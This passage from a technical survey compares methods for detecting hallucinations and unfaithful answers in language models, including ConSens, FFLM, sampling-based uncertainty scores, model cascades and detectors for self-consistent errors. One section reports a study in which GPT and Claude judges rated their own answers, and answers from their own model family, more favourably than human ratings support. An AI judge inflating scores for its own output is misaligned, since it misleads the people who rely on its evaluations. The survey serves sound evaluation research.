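CoP correlated better with human judgments than the plain probability did on four sets of ratings. On the two sets for CNN and Daily Mail articles, its Pearson correlations (multiplied by 100) were 73.0 and 56.1, compared with 71.4 and 55.8 for the plain probability. On the two for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, they were 26.6 and 22.8, compared with 22.7 and 17.4. The gains were larger on XSum, but CoP's agreement with people there remained low.

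Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, combined three contrasts in a metric called FFLM. With D for the document and Y for the summary, they are:

- A = ln p(Y | D) − ln p(Y), the gain in the summary's probability from the document. This is the closest to ConSens.
- B = ln p(D | Y) − ln p(D), the gain in the document's probability from the summary.
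- C = ln p(Y | D) − ln p(Y | Y, D), which is CoP with the sign reversed.

FFLM averages each contrast over the words in question and multiplies each word's difference by e^p, where p is the probability from the contrast's first term. Jia and colleagues wanted improbable words to count for more, and the logarithms have that effect. The weights partly work against it, because they rise from 1 for a very improbable word to 2.7 for a certain one. For rating summaries, the final score is

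FFLM = 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.5C.

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The probabilities come from LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words that the summary shares with the document.

| Metric | FRANK (CNN) | QAGS (CNN) | SummEval (CNN) | FRANK (XSum) | QAGS (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 25.2 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
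| A alone | 26.4 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| B alone | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| C alone | 54.6 | 67.9 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| FFLM | 56.0 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 46.0 | – | 35.0 | 27.0 | – |

Contrast A does worse than counting shared word pairs on all three sets of CNN summaries. A likely reason is that its score depends on how surprising a summary is as well as how faithful it is. The document raises the probability of a correct summary much more when the summary is full of obscure names than when it describes a familiar event. ConSens may have the same problem when it ranks answers to different questions, but its second and third experiments did not require such rankings.

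FFLM did better than its best single component on four of the five sets, though by less than two points on two of them. Jia and colleagues also tested it on six sets of summaries labelled consistent or inconsistent, and it beat ChatGPT on five. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 59% to 84% across the six sets, compared with 50% for guessing. For these tests they tuned the three weights separately on each validation set, an advantage that a user without labelled data wouldn't have.

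### Answers the model already knows

The bottom row of the Shakespeare example shows the main weakness of comparing probabilities with and without a context. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether this weakness matters in practice. They gave open models questions with five retrieved passages each, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model reported the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded cases where the new answer contained both numbers or neither.

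Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classified answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify these answers without editing the passages and regenerating the answers. Their reimplementation of ConSens had an average AUROC of 0.70. Using the same kind of contrast on only the disputed number raised this to 0.79, because averaging over a sentence mixes one informative word with a dozen others. An NLI model, which tests whether the passages support the answer, scored 0.51, about the same as chance.

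ConSens therefore carries some information about where an answer came from, but the results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that most of this information concerns what the model already knew. The model could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220. A contrast with and without the context tends to give such answers low scores, even though the model's behaviour depended on the context. The AUROC of the contrast at the disputed number was 0.65 among claims the model already knew and 0.81 among the rest.

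The contrast also performed no better than the measurement without the context alone. On the same model, the entropy at the disputed number had an AUROC of 0.778 without the context and 0.501 with it, and the change between the two had an AUROC of 0.776. The ConSens formula helps explain this. When the context contains the answer, P_C is usually close to 1, so the score is close to (P_E − 1) / (P_E + 1), which depends only on P_E, the answer's perplexity without the context.

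The labels in this test are imperfect, because a model may have used a passage and still reject an implausible edit to it. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

Among the limitations of ConSens, Vankov and colleagues list its need for access to word probabilities and its nonlinear scale, on which a score of 0.8 doesn't mean twice the influence of 0.4. They don't list answers the evaluator already knows, though their choice of a small evaluator helps because it knows fewer of them. They also present the score as a measure of influence. By that measure, a low score for Shakespeare is correct because the context added little, but it doesn't show that the answer is unfaithful.

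Jia and colleagues set a stricter standard for summaries. They want a summary to depend on the document rather than on knowledge stored in the model, and they count a true statement as unfaithful if the document doesn't contain it. That standard justifies a low score for the answer "William Shakespeare" when the context gives only opening hours, but not when the context names him as the author.

CoP does not penalise the known answer. When the document contains the author's name, the word "Shakespeare" is already almost certain, and showing the summary as well changes little. The same thing happens when the document omits the name but the model has memorised it, so CoP can miss a well-known fact added to a summary. Jia and colleagues' analysis of error types is consistent with this. Contrasts A and B did relatively well on a group of errors that includes content missing from the article,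 while C did relatively well on other kinds, such as wrong entities. This is a good reason to use both kinds of contrast.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests a model's behaviour instead of using probabilities. The model receives the same question twice, once with a context that contains the key fact and once with a context that lacks it. It should answer in the first case and reply "I don't know" in the second. A correct answer without the key fact suggests that the model used its memory. The test doesn't penalize a faithful answer for being well known. But it requires prepared pairs of contexts, and it measures how a model generally behaves rather than where a particular answer came from.

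### Influence without support

A context can also make a false answer more probable. Suppose a clinic's record states that a doctor raised a dose from 20 to 35 milligrams, and a model gives the new dose as 20. That answer might have a probability of 0.02 without the record and 0.20 with it, because 20 appears in the record. The wrong answer would then have a ConSens score of (50 − 5) / (50 + 5), or 0.82.

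The experiments contain milder examples. The sentence about David Baker's protein research doesn't call him a biochemist or a computational biologist, yet the answer that does scores 0.91. In the test that removed key sentences from abstracts, 90% of the resulting scores lay between −0.63 and 1.0. Some answers therefore kept very high scores without the evidence for them, probably because the rest of the abstract still supplied the topic and vocabulary.

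*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters for making models more faithful. The study used questions whose contexts contradicted the models' knowledge, and separated answers that ignored the context from answers that used it wrongly. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage, with totals calculated for this report. "Prompting" instructs the model to rely on the context, and "decoding" changes how the model selects words to give the context more weight.

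| Method | MuSiQue: ignored | MuSiQue: misused | MuSiQue: total | SQuAD: ignored | SQuAD: misused | SQuAD: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| Prompting | 9.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| Decoding | 7.3 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 25.4 |

Decoding almost halved the number of answers that ignored the context, but total errors rose on both datasets. A metric that measures only the context's influence would probably have shown an improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the new errors to suppressing the model's own knowledge, which it also needs to interpret the context.

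### When the context contradicts the model's knowledge

The two sources conflict most clearly in FaithEval's questions with false passages, such as the one about magnetic wood. Ming and colleagues count "magnetic" as the correct answer to that question, although the true answer is "buoyant". They used a program to check that every word of each false answer appeared in its passage.

Suppose the passage raises an evaluator model's probability for "magnetic" from 0.01 to 0.60 and lowers its probability for "buoyant" from 0.70 to 0.30. ConSens is then 0.97 for "magnetic" and −0.40 for "buoyant", so the answer that FaithEval counts as correct scores higher. A user who wants true statements about wood would need the opposite ranking. No single score can give both rankings, whatever its formula, so the person running the evaluation has to choose whether the passage or the facts about wood should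 prevail, or report two scores.

Current models can switch between a document and their own knowledge when a prompt tells them which to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. Told to use only the document, all five gave its answer essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer in 6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. Many of the facts are obscure, and without a document the models correctly answered only 40% to 62% of the larger set these questions came from, so they often had no correct answer to give instead. Even so, a high ConSens score would be a success under the first instruction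 and a failure under the second.

The conflict seems to matter less when the task is only to put supplied data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true and false data about Czech and Slovak subjects. The main judge, Kimi K3, rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect was three to four times as large with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as judge, but still small.

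In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on FaithEval and other datasets whose contexts support false answers. They kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without a context, and they counted the context's false answer as incorrect, whereas FaithEval counts it as correct. On FaithEval, the models mostly kept to what they knew. On the other datasets, which include professional questions about health, economics and psychology, they adopted the false answer more often than not. Luo and colleagues suggest that FaithEval's claims are easy to resist because they are obviously false.

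This result doesn't mean newer models are less faithful than GPT-4o was in 2024. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification and an answer, whereas FaithEval explicitly limits the model to the context. Without that limit, it is sensible to reject the claim that wood is magnetic.

A model can also report what the context says and add that it appears to be wrong. About a third of the responses in Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests pointed out the conflict. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited value, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source in 26% of all records. Such an answer is faithful to the passage and open about the model's own knowledge, but ConSens is badly suited to scoring it. The passage makes some words in the answer more probable and others less probable, and because the score averages 1/p, one very improbable word in the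 objection could determine the score.

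## Combining self-comparison with other signals

Every kind of self-comparison misses some errors. Samples can all give the same false answer, and a probability contrast is not very informative when the evaluator already knew the answer. Combining scores helps only if some of them catch errors the others miss. KoLA averages its three similarities with equal weight. Other researchers use labelled examples to set weights or thresholds.

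### Tuning the weights

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, combine three kinds of evidence about an answer:

- Sampling scores compare the answer with 15 further samples. They include the share of exact matches, an NLI model's estimate that the samples don't contradict the answer, and semantic entropy rescaled so that 1 means full agreement.
- Probability scores use the model's own word probabilities, either their geometric mean or the lowest one.
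- Judge scores come from asking a model whether the answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0.

All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more confidence. The combined score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. If an answer scores 0.9 for sample agreement, 0.6 for word probability and 0 from the judge, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.45 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.63. To choose the weights, a search program tries many sets on answers already graded as right or wrong. It keeps the set with the best AUROC, or tunes the weights and the threshold together for the best F1.

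Bouchard and Chauhan tested this on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well each method picks out Gemini 1.0 Pro's correct answers, on questions held out from the tuning.

| Benchmark | Best sampling score | Best probability score | Best judge | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
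| NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (open questions) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The weighted average beat the best single score on one benchmark, tied on two and lost on three. The search could have put all the weight on the best single score, so the losses mean that either the weights partly fitted accidents of the tuning data or the search missed the best weights. Some of the high F1 figures are less impressive than they look. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82.

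The comparison puts the average at a slight disadvantage, though, because nobody knows in advance which single score will be best, and the best one changed between benchmarks. An extended version of the study, also titled *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, covers four models. In that version, the average beat the best single score in 18 of 24 cases by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1.

The gains are more consistent in a follow-up on newer models. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets of short answers, long answers and code. Besides the weighted average, they tried three standard classifiers that learn from the same scores. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The average gain on the five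 sets of short questions was about 0.03, based on the published figures. Both sides of this comparison seem to have an advantage a user would lack, because the study reports the best single score and the best of four combination methods.

The simpler methods often showed a gain with about 100 labelled answers. Combinations tuned on one dataset beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings when applied to another dataset from the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between fields or between models.

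### Why similar scores add little

The same study compared combinations limited to one kind of input. Combining scores that need only text beat the best single score of that kind in 19 of 20 settings, while combining only word-probability scores did so in 11 of 20. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the probability scores are too similar to one another.

Suppose, for example, that score A averages one standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and that all scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the AUROC is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Score A has a d of 1, so its AUROC is 0.760.

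Score B is as good as A, but the two have a correlation of 0.9 among right answers and among wrong ones. Score C is weaker, with d = 0.7, but is independent of A within each group. Averaging two scores with correlation ρ averages their distances and multiplies the standard deviation by √((1 + ρ) / 2).

| Score | Distance between averages | Standard deviation | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
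| C alone | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.690 |
| Average of A and B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.766 |
| Average of A and C | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.802 |

Adding B, a good score but one similar to A, gains 0.006. B makes nearly the same mistakes as A, so averaging them cancels very little of the noise. Adding the weaker, independent score instead gains 0.042.

Adding an independent score can still make the result worse if that score is very weak. With equal weights, C would do this if its own AUROC were below about 0.62. Tuned weights avoid this by giving a weak score less influence.

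### A statistical test over several scores

A weighted average doesn't guarantee any limit on how often it will wrongly flag a good answer. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) instead start from a chosen false-alarm rate in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*.

Their method needs a calibration set of prompts that the model is known to answer well. For each score, it asks how unusual a new prompt would be among these good ones. If higher scores mean more disagreement between samples, the p-value is

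q = (1 + number of calibration prompts with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts).

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration prompts have a semantic entropy at least as high as the new prompt's. Then q is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so entropy this high would be rare for a prompt the model answers well.

With several scores, some p-values will be low by chance. If four independent scores each wrongly flagged 10% of good prompts, flagging a prompt whenever any of them did so would catch 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the good prompts. Li and colleagues therefore sort the K p-values from lowest to highest and flag the prompt if, for some position j in that order,

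q_j ≤ (j / K) × α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and ε is a small margin for the limited size of the calibration set. The sum of fractions keeps the rule valid when the scores depend on each other. A prompt can fail because of one very unusual score or two moderately unusual ones. With four scores, α = 0.10 and ε set to 0 for simplicity, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A prompt with p-values of 0.02, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 passes. A prompt with p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.40 fails because its second-lowest value is below 0.024.

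The rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with high probability if the calibration set is large enough and the good prompts encountered in use resemble those in the set. The guarantee does not cover how many bad prompts the rule will catch.

The test used four open models with 20 samples per prompt, on TriviaQA's trivia questions and CoQA's questions about a paragraph. All four scores measure agreement among the same samples. Two are versions of semantic entropy. The other two are lexical similarity, which adds up ROUGE-L between the samples, and the spectral score, which treats the samples as a network with stronger links between similar answers. The table gives the share of bad prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, averaged here over the four models.

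| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | Lowest of the eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53.3% | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Alternative semantic entropy | 65.7% | 85.0% | 56.3% |
| Spectral score | 64.4% | 86.4% | 61.1% |
| Lexical similarity | 61.8% | 44.3% | 29.6% |
| Combined test | 65.4% | 86.7% | 57.2% |

The combined test protects users from relying on a single score that works poorly on their data. Lexical similarity, for example, did best for two models on CoQA but worst for all four on TriviaQA. The combined test hardly improves on a good single score, though. Across all eight results, it detected 76.1% of bad prompts, compared with 75.4% for the spectral score alone. Small gains are expected when every score uses the same samples. When Li and colleagues mixed the two datasets and used 3,000 calibration prompts, the gain was larger on three models, where the combined test did about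 three points better than the best single score. On the fourth, it did about three points worse.

Li and colleagues replaced the theoretical multiplier in the rule with one chosen to produce a 10% false-alarm rate in the experiment, so these results don't test the guarantee. They also note that their usual 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. The theoretical limits may be stricter and catch fewer bad prompts.

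Another problem is that the labels favour scores that measure variation between samples, because that variation is built into the labels. A sample counts as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeds 0.3, and a prompt counts as good only if at least 18 of its 20 samples are right. A prompt with 15 right answers and five wrong ones is therefore labelled bad, even if the answer a user would see is correct.

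### Calling a second model only when needed

If scores from the same samples overlap so much, a better formula for comparing them may not help. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a neural network on labelled examples. The network received the full table of entailment scores between a model's samples, so it could learn almost any way of combining them. The best existing formula came close to the trained network in every setting. The network's performance only estimates the limit of what these scores can achieve, but the result suggests that further progress needs other information.

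Xue and colleagues get it from a second model, as SAC3 does, but they try to avoid calling that model for every question. Their cascade works as follows:

1. The first model answers the question ten times. Its disagreement score is 1 minus the average entailment between its samples.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the method accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the method flags the answer.
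3. For scores in between, the second model also answers ten times. The method then flags the answer if the disagreement between the two models' samples exceeds a third threshold.

For example, with a lower threshold of 0.2 and an upper threshold of 0.7, an answer that scores 0.1 would be accepted, one that scores 0.8 would be flagged, and one that scores 0.4 would go to the second model. Choosing the thresholds requires a set of labelled answers.

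The test covered 20 pairs of open models and three sets of questions, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. The table shows the results with Llama 3 70B as the second model, averaged over the models it checked. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the cascade must call Llama to keep 70% or 95% of the largest gain.

| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC | Calls for 70% of the gain | Calls for 95% of the gain |
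|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is much larger than the gain the combined test achieved by adding more scores from the same samples. Calling the second model selectively saves only a modest amount of compute, because keeping nearly all the gain means calling it for most questions. Even at 40% of questions, checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about four times the original compute.

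The second model can help even if it is weaker than the first. Llama 2 13B improved the checking of Llama 3 70B, but the results were best with an intermediate number of calls. With more calls, the weaker model's answers presumably replaced too many good decisions.

If the first model gives the same false answer ten times, its disagreement score is close to zero, so the cascade accepts the answer without checking it with the second model. Lowering the first threshold would send more of these answers to the second model but require more calls, which may partly explain why the last part of the gain takes so many.

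### Samples or a direct question

A simpler alternative to comparing samples is to ask a strong model which parts of an answer are false. In Bouchard and Chauhan's test, model judges did worse than sampling scores on every benchmark, but those judges were early models. In a 2025 SemEval competition, participants had to find the false parts of answers that various open models had written in 14 languages, and their results can be compared with human marking.

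Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compared three approaches. The simplest asks GPT-4o-mini to mark the false passages, either directly or in two steps. The other two generate alternative answers to the question, either with the model that wrote the original or with GPT-4o-mini. A program then matches each word or word piece in the original with its closest counterpart in every alternative and takes the median similarity. Pieces whose median falls below a threshold count as false, and a word counts as false if most of its pieces do.

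The score is the overlap between the system's marking and the human marking, calculated as the amount of text marked by both divided by the amount marked by either. If people mark four characters and the system marks five, including three of the same ones, the overlap is 3/6, or 50%. The table includes a baseline that marks the whole answer as false.

| Language | Mark everything | Two-step prompt | Alternatives from GPT-4o-mini | Alternatives from the same model |
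|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 48.6% | 53.8% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| French | 45.4% | 48.6% | 57.1% | 47.5% |
| Chinese | 47.7% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 44.6% |
| English | 34.9% | 48.5% | 41.8% | 36.3% |
| Hindi | 27.1% | 61.8% | 50.9% | 38.8% |
| Italian | 28.3% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Average of ten languages | 37.5% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Average of four further languages | 26.9% | 49.9% | 41.5% | 28.1% |

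Prompting worked best on average, and self-comparison was only slightly better than marking everything. In Chinese, all three methods shown did worse than that baseline. But in French and Finnish, comparing GPT-4o-mini's alternative answers worked better than asking it to mark the errors itself. Wastl and colleagues suggest that the model could answer these questions correctly but was worse at locating the errors.

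The four additional languages had no labelled examples for setting thresholds, so the researchers borrowed thresholds from other languages. Self-comparison then lost nearly all its advantage over the baseline, while prompting, which needs no threshold, did almost as well as before. Self-comparison worked better on answers from models with more than 8 billion parameters, where it usually beat prompting. Different models wrote the answers in different languages, and some groups are very small, so the effect of model size is hard to separate from that of language.

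Since the two approaches fail in different places, combining them might work better than using either alone. Based on the numerical example, we would expect this if their errors are fairly independent, but the study did not test prompting and samples together.

### When a model judges its own text

Many combined methods use the same model to produce answers and to judge them. BSDetector, an earlier method that Bouchard and Chauhan build on, averages the agreement among a model's samples with that model's verdict on its own answer. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents software that makes such combinations easy to set up. An example in the original study combines the model's verdict on its own answer with two sampling scores and one probability score.

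A model might be too generous to its own text. Testing this takes some care, because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply have written better answers. A lenient judge will also give higher scores than people do, whoever wrote the text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these effects with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b × human score + g + f,

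where a and b describe how the judge's scale relates to the human one. The term g applies only when the judge wrote the text, and f only when another model from the same family did. The full version also allows for differences between the qualities rated. In the study's illustration, b is 0.8, g is 0.25, and a is 0. Two texts that people rate at 0.5 then get 0.65 if the judge wrote them and 0.40 if another model did.

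Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer for six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, most strongly on faithfulness.

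The effects are small, but the self-bias could still reverse the ranking of two good models. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was comparable to the gap of about 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human ratings are an imperfect standard, since agreement between annotators averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, and the low alpha may partly reflect how rarely they gave low scores. The main results also held when ratings from other families' models replaced the human ones.

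When a judge is used to detect errors in a single model's answers, adding a constant bonus such as 0.02 to every score changes neither the order of the answers nor the AUROC. Only the threshold needs to change, and tuning it on labelled answers does that automatically. The bonus is a bigger problem when a benchmark compares models, because only one of them receives it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias or, when no human ratings exist, using a panel of judges from several model families.

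Shared errors are more serious for detection. If a model learned a false date in training, it may write that date, repeat it in every sample, give it a high probability and then judge it correct. The combined score counts these as four pieces of evidence, although they all come from one error. Suppose 30% of a model's wrong answers are of this kind and their scores are indistinguishable from those of right answers. Even if the combined score separates the other 70% perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, however the signals are weighted.

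Using another model as judge helps only if that model doesn't share the error. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results for Gemini, the best judge was Gemini itself on three benchmarks and another model on the other three. So a different judge was no more reliable overall in that test, but it could still add more to a combination if it made different mistakes.

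## What the cases share, where they differ, and what human labels show

The main self-contrast metrics differ in what they change between the two outputs they compare, so their scores give evidence about different kinds of knowledge. The table gives one main result for each metric.

| Method | What changes | What the score compares | What it bears on | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
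| KoLA's self-contrast | True events added to the prompt | Two continuations | Supplied facts | Human ratings of faithfulness | Spearman 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT (prompt version) | Random draw | Each sentence with 20 samples | Parametric knowledge | Human labels for sentences | PR-AUC 0.93 (chance is 0.73) |
| Semantic entropy | Random draw | Meanings of the samples | Parametric knowledge | GPT-4 with reference answers | AUROC 0.79 |
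| Gap-filling | Second attempt at the same fact | Two sentences | Parametric knowledge and the earlier text | Human labels for contradictions | F1 0.84 |
| SAC3 (rewording only) | Wording of the question | Short answers | Parametric knowledge | Hand-labelled answers | AUROC 0.77 and 0.81 |
| IUQ | Long answer removed, new questions asked | A claim with new answers | Parametric knowledge | GPT-4o with Wikipedia | AUROC 0.74 and 0.86 |
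| ConSens | Context removed | Probabilities of one answer | Context | Known from how each item was built | AUROC 0.88 to 0.93 |
| FFLM | Document or summary added to the prompt | Probabilities of a summary and its document | Context | Human ratings of summaries | Spearman 0.25 to 0.65 |

In most of these methods a large difference counts against the text, but in ConSens it counts in the text's favour. KoLA's comparison supports both readings. Labelled outputs are needed to show whether a difference indicates an error.

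### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table doesn't show that SelfCheckGPT, at 0.93, beats semantic entropy, at 0.79, because the two figures are different statistics. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common errors are. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 0.79 and its scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, its correlation with the labels is about 0.50 when half of the answers are wrong and about 0.32 when one in ten is.

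The methods also score different things. SelfCheckGPT rates sentences and passages, semantic entropy rates the answers to a question, and KoLA ranks whole models. Averaging over 95 items makes a ranking of models steadier, because random errors largely cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel, and the errors behind KoLA's high self-contrast scores for models that seem to have ignored the facts are probably systematic.

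Even on a single dataset, which detector scores better can depend on how the results are averaged. *HalluScan* ran six detectors on the same 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Hallucinations made up 93% of the answers on one set of questions, 74% on another and 2.5% on the third. Over all the answers together, self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims, had an AUROC of 0.688. Self-consistency, which measures how far the claims in five samples overlap, had 0.638. When the study instead averaged the results for each model and question set, self-consistency scored higher, at 0.686 against 0.627. Much of its lead came from the set with few hallucinations, where its AUROC of 0.93 depends on five hallucinated answers out of 200.

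Some datasets make detection artificially easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets and found that four put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a control that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier trained on a model's internal states scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

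SelfCheckGPT did not benefit from this flaw. With Llama 3.3 70B, its NLI version scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on all six datasets. Across 12 models, it averaged 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.56 on HaluBench, which covers several fields. The test may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, however. Both sets contain equal numbers of good and bad answers for every model, which suggests that the models didn't write the answers. If so, SelfCheckGPT was measuring whether a model agrees with someone else's text.

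### Errors the model repeats

A more basic weakness of both sampling and re-asking is that a model may give the same false answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. In their test, a model answers a question at temperature 0. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5. The error counts as self-consistent only if all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer, using the method semantic entropy uses to compare meanings.

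This is a strict definition. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so more than half of such errors would count as inconsistent. The low temperature has the opposite effect: it makes more errors count as consistent, because the samples are more alike than they would be at SelfCheckGPT's temperature of 1.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each. The large model makes half as many errors, but the share of its errors that it always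 repeats is 50%, up from 25%.

The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives AUROCs, averaged for this report over both sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from a model's internal states.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
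|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average word probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This is almost inevitable because the samples for such an error all mean the same by definition, which gives an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. A right answer can therefore only tie with the error or look more doubtful. If a share z of the right answers also has zero entropy, the AUROC is z/2, because a tie counts as half. Two of the eight results were just above 0.5. The detector drew its own ten samples, which may have varied a little, and that would explain these results.

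The AUROC for all errors is the average of the two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With these figures, semantic entropy would score 0.80 if 20% of errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. The same detector can do worse on a larger model just because the larger model no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch.

In weak models, even strong agreement among outputs may be poor evidence of faithfulness. When *HalluScan* ranked its 600 answers by self-consistency, 36% of those in the top eighth were hallucinations. Semantic entropy, which should be higher for hallucinations, tended to be slightly higher for correct answers. *HalluScan* attributes this to the small models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and varying their answers more when they were right.

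The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose relies on different models making different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent one. They therefore have a second model read the question and the answer, and train another probe on that model's internal states. The combined score is

s = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where s₁ comes from the probe on the model that wrote the answer and s₂ from the probe on the second model. The researchers choose λ with labelled examples. The method needs one pass through the second model instead of ten or more new answers.

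On self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B as the second model and to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. The best λ was 0.85 for the larger Llama and 1 for Qwen2.5-72B, and a λ of 1 leaves out the first model's probe. So the improvement comes mainly from using a stronger model, and the method involves very little self-comparison.

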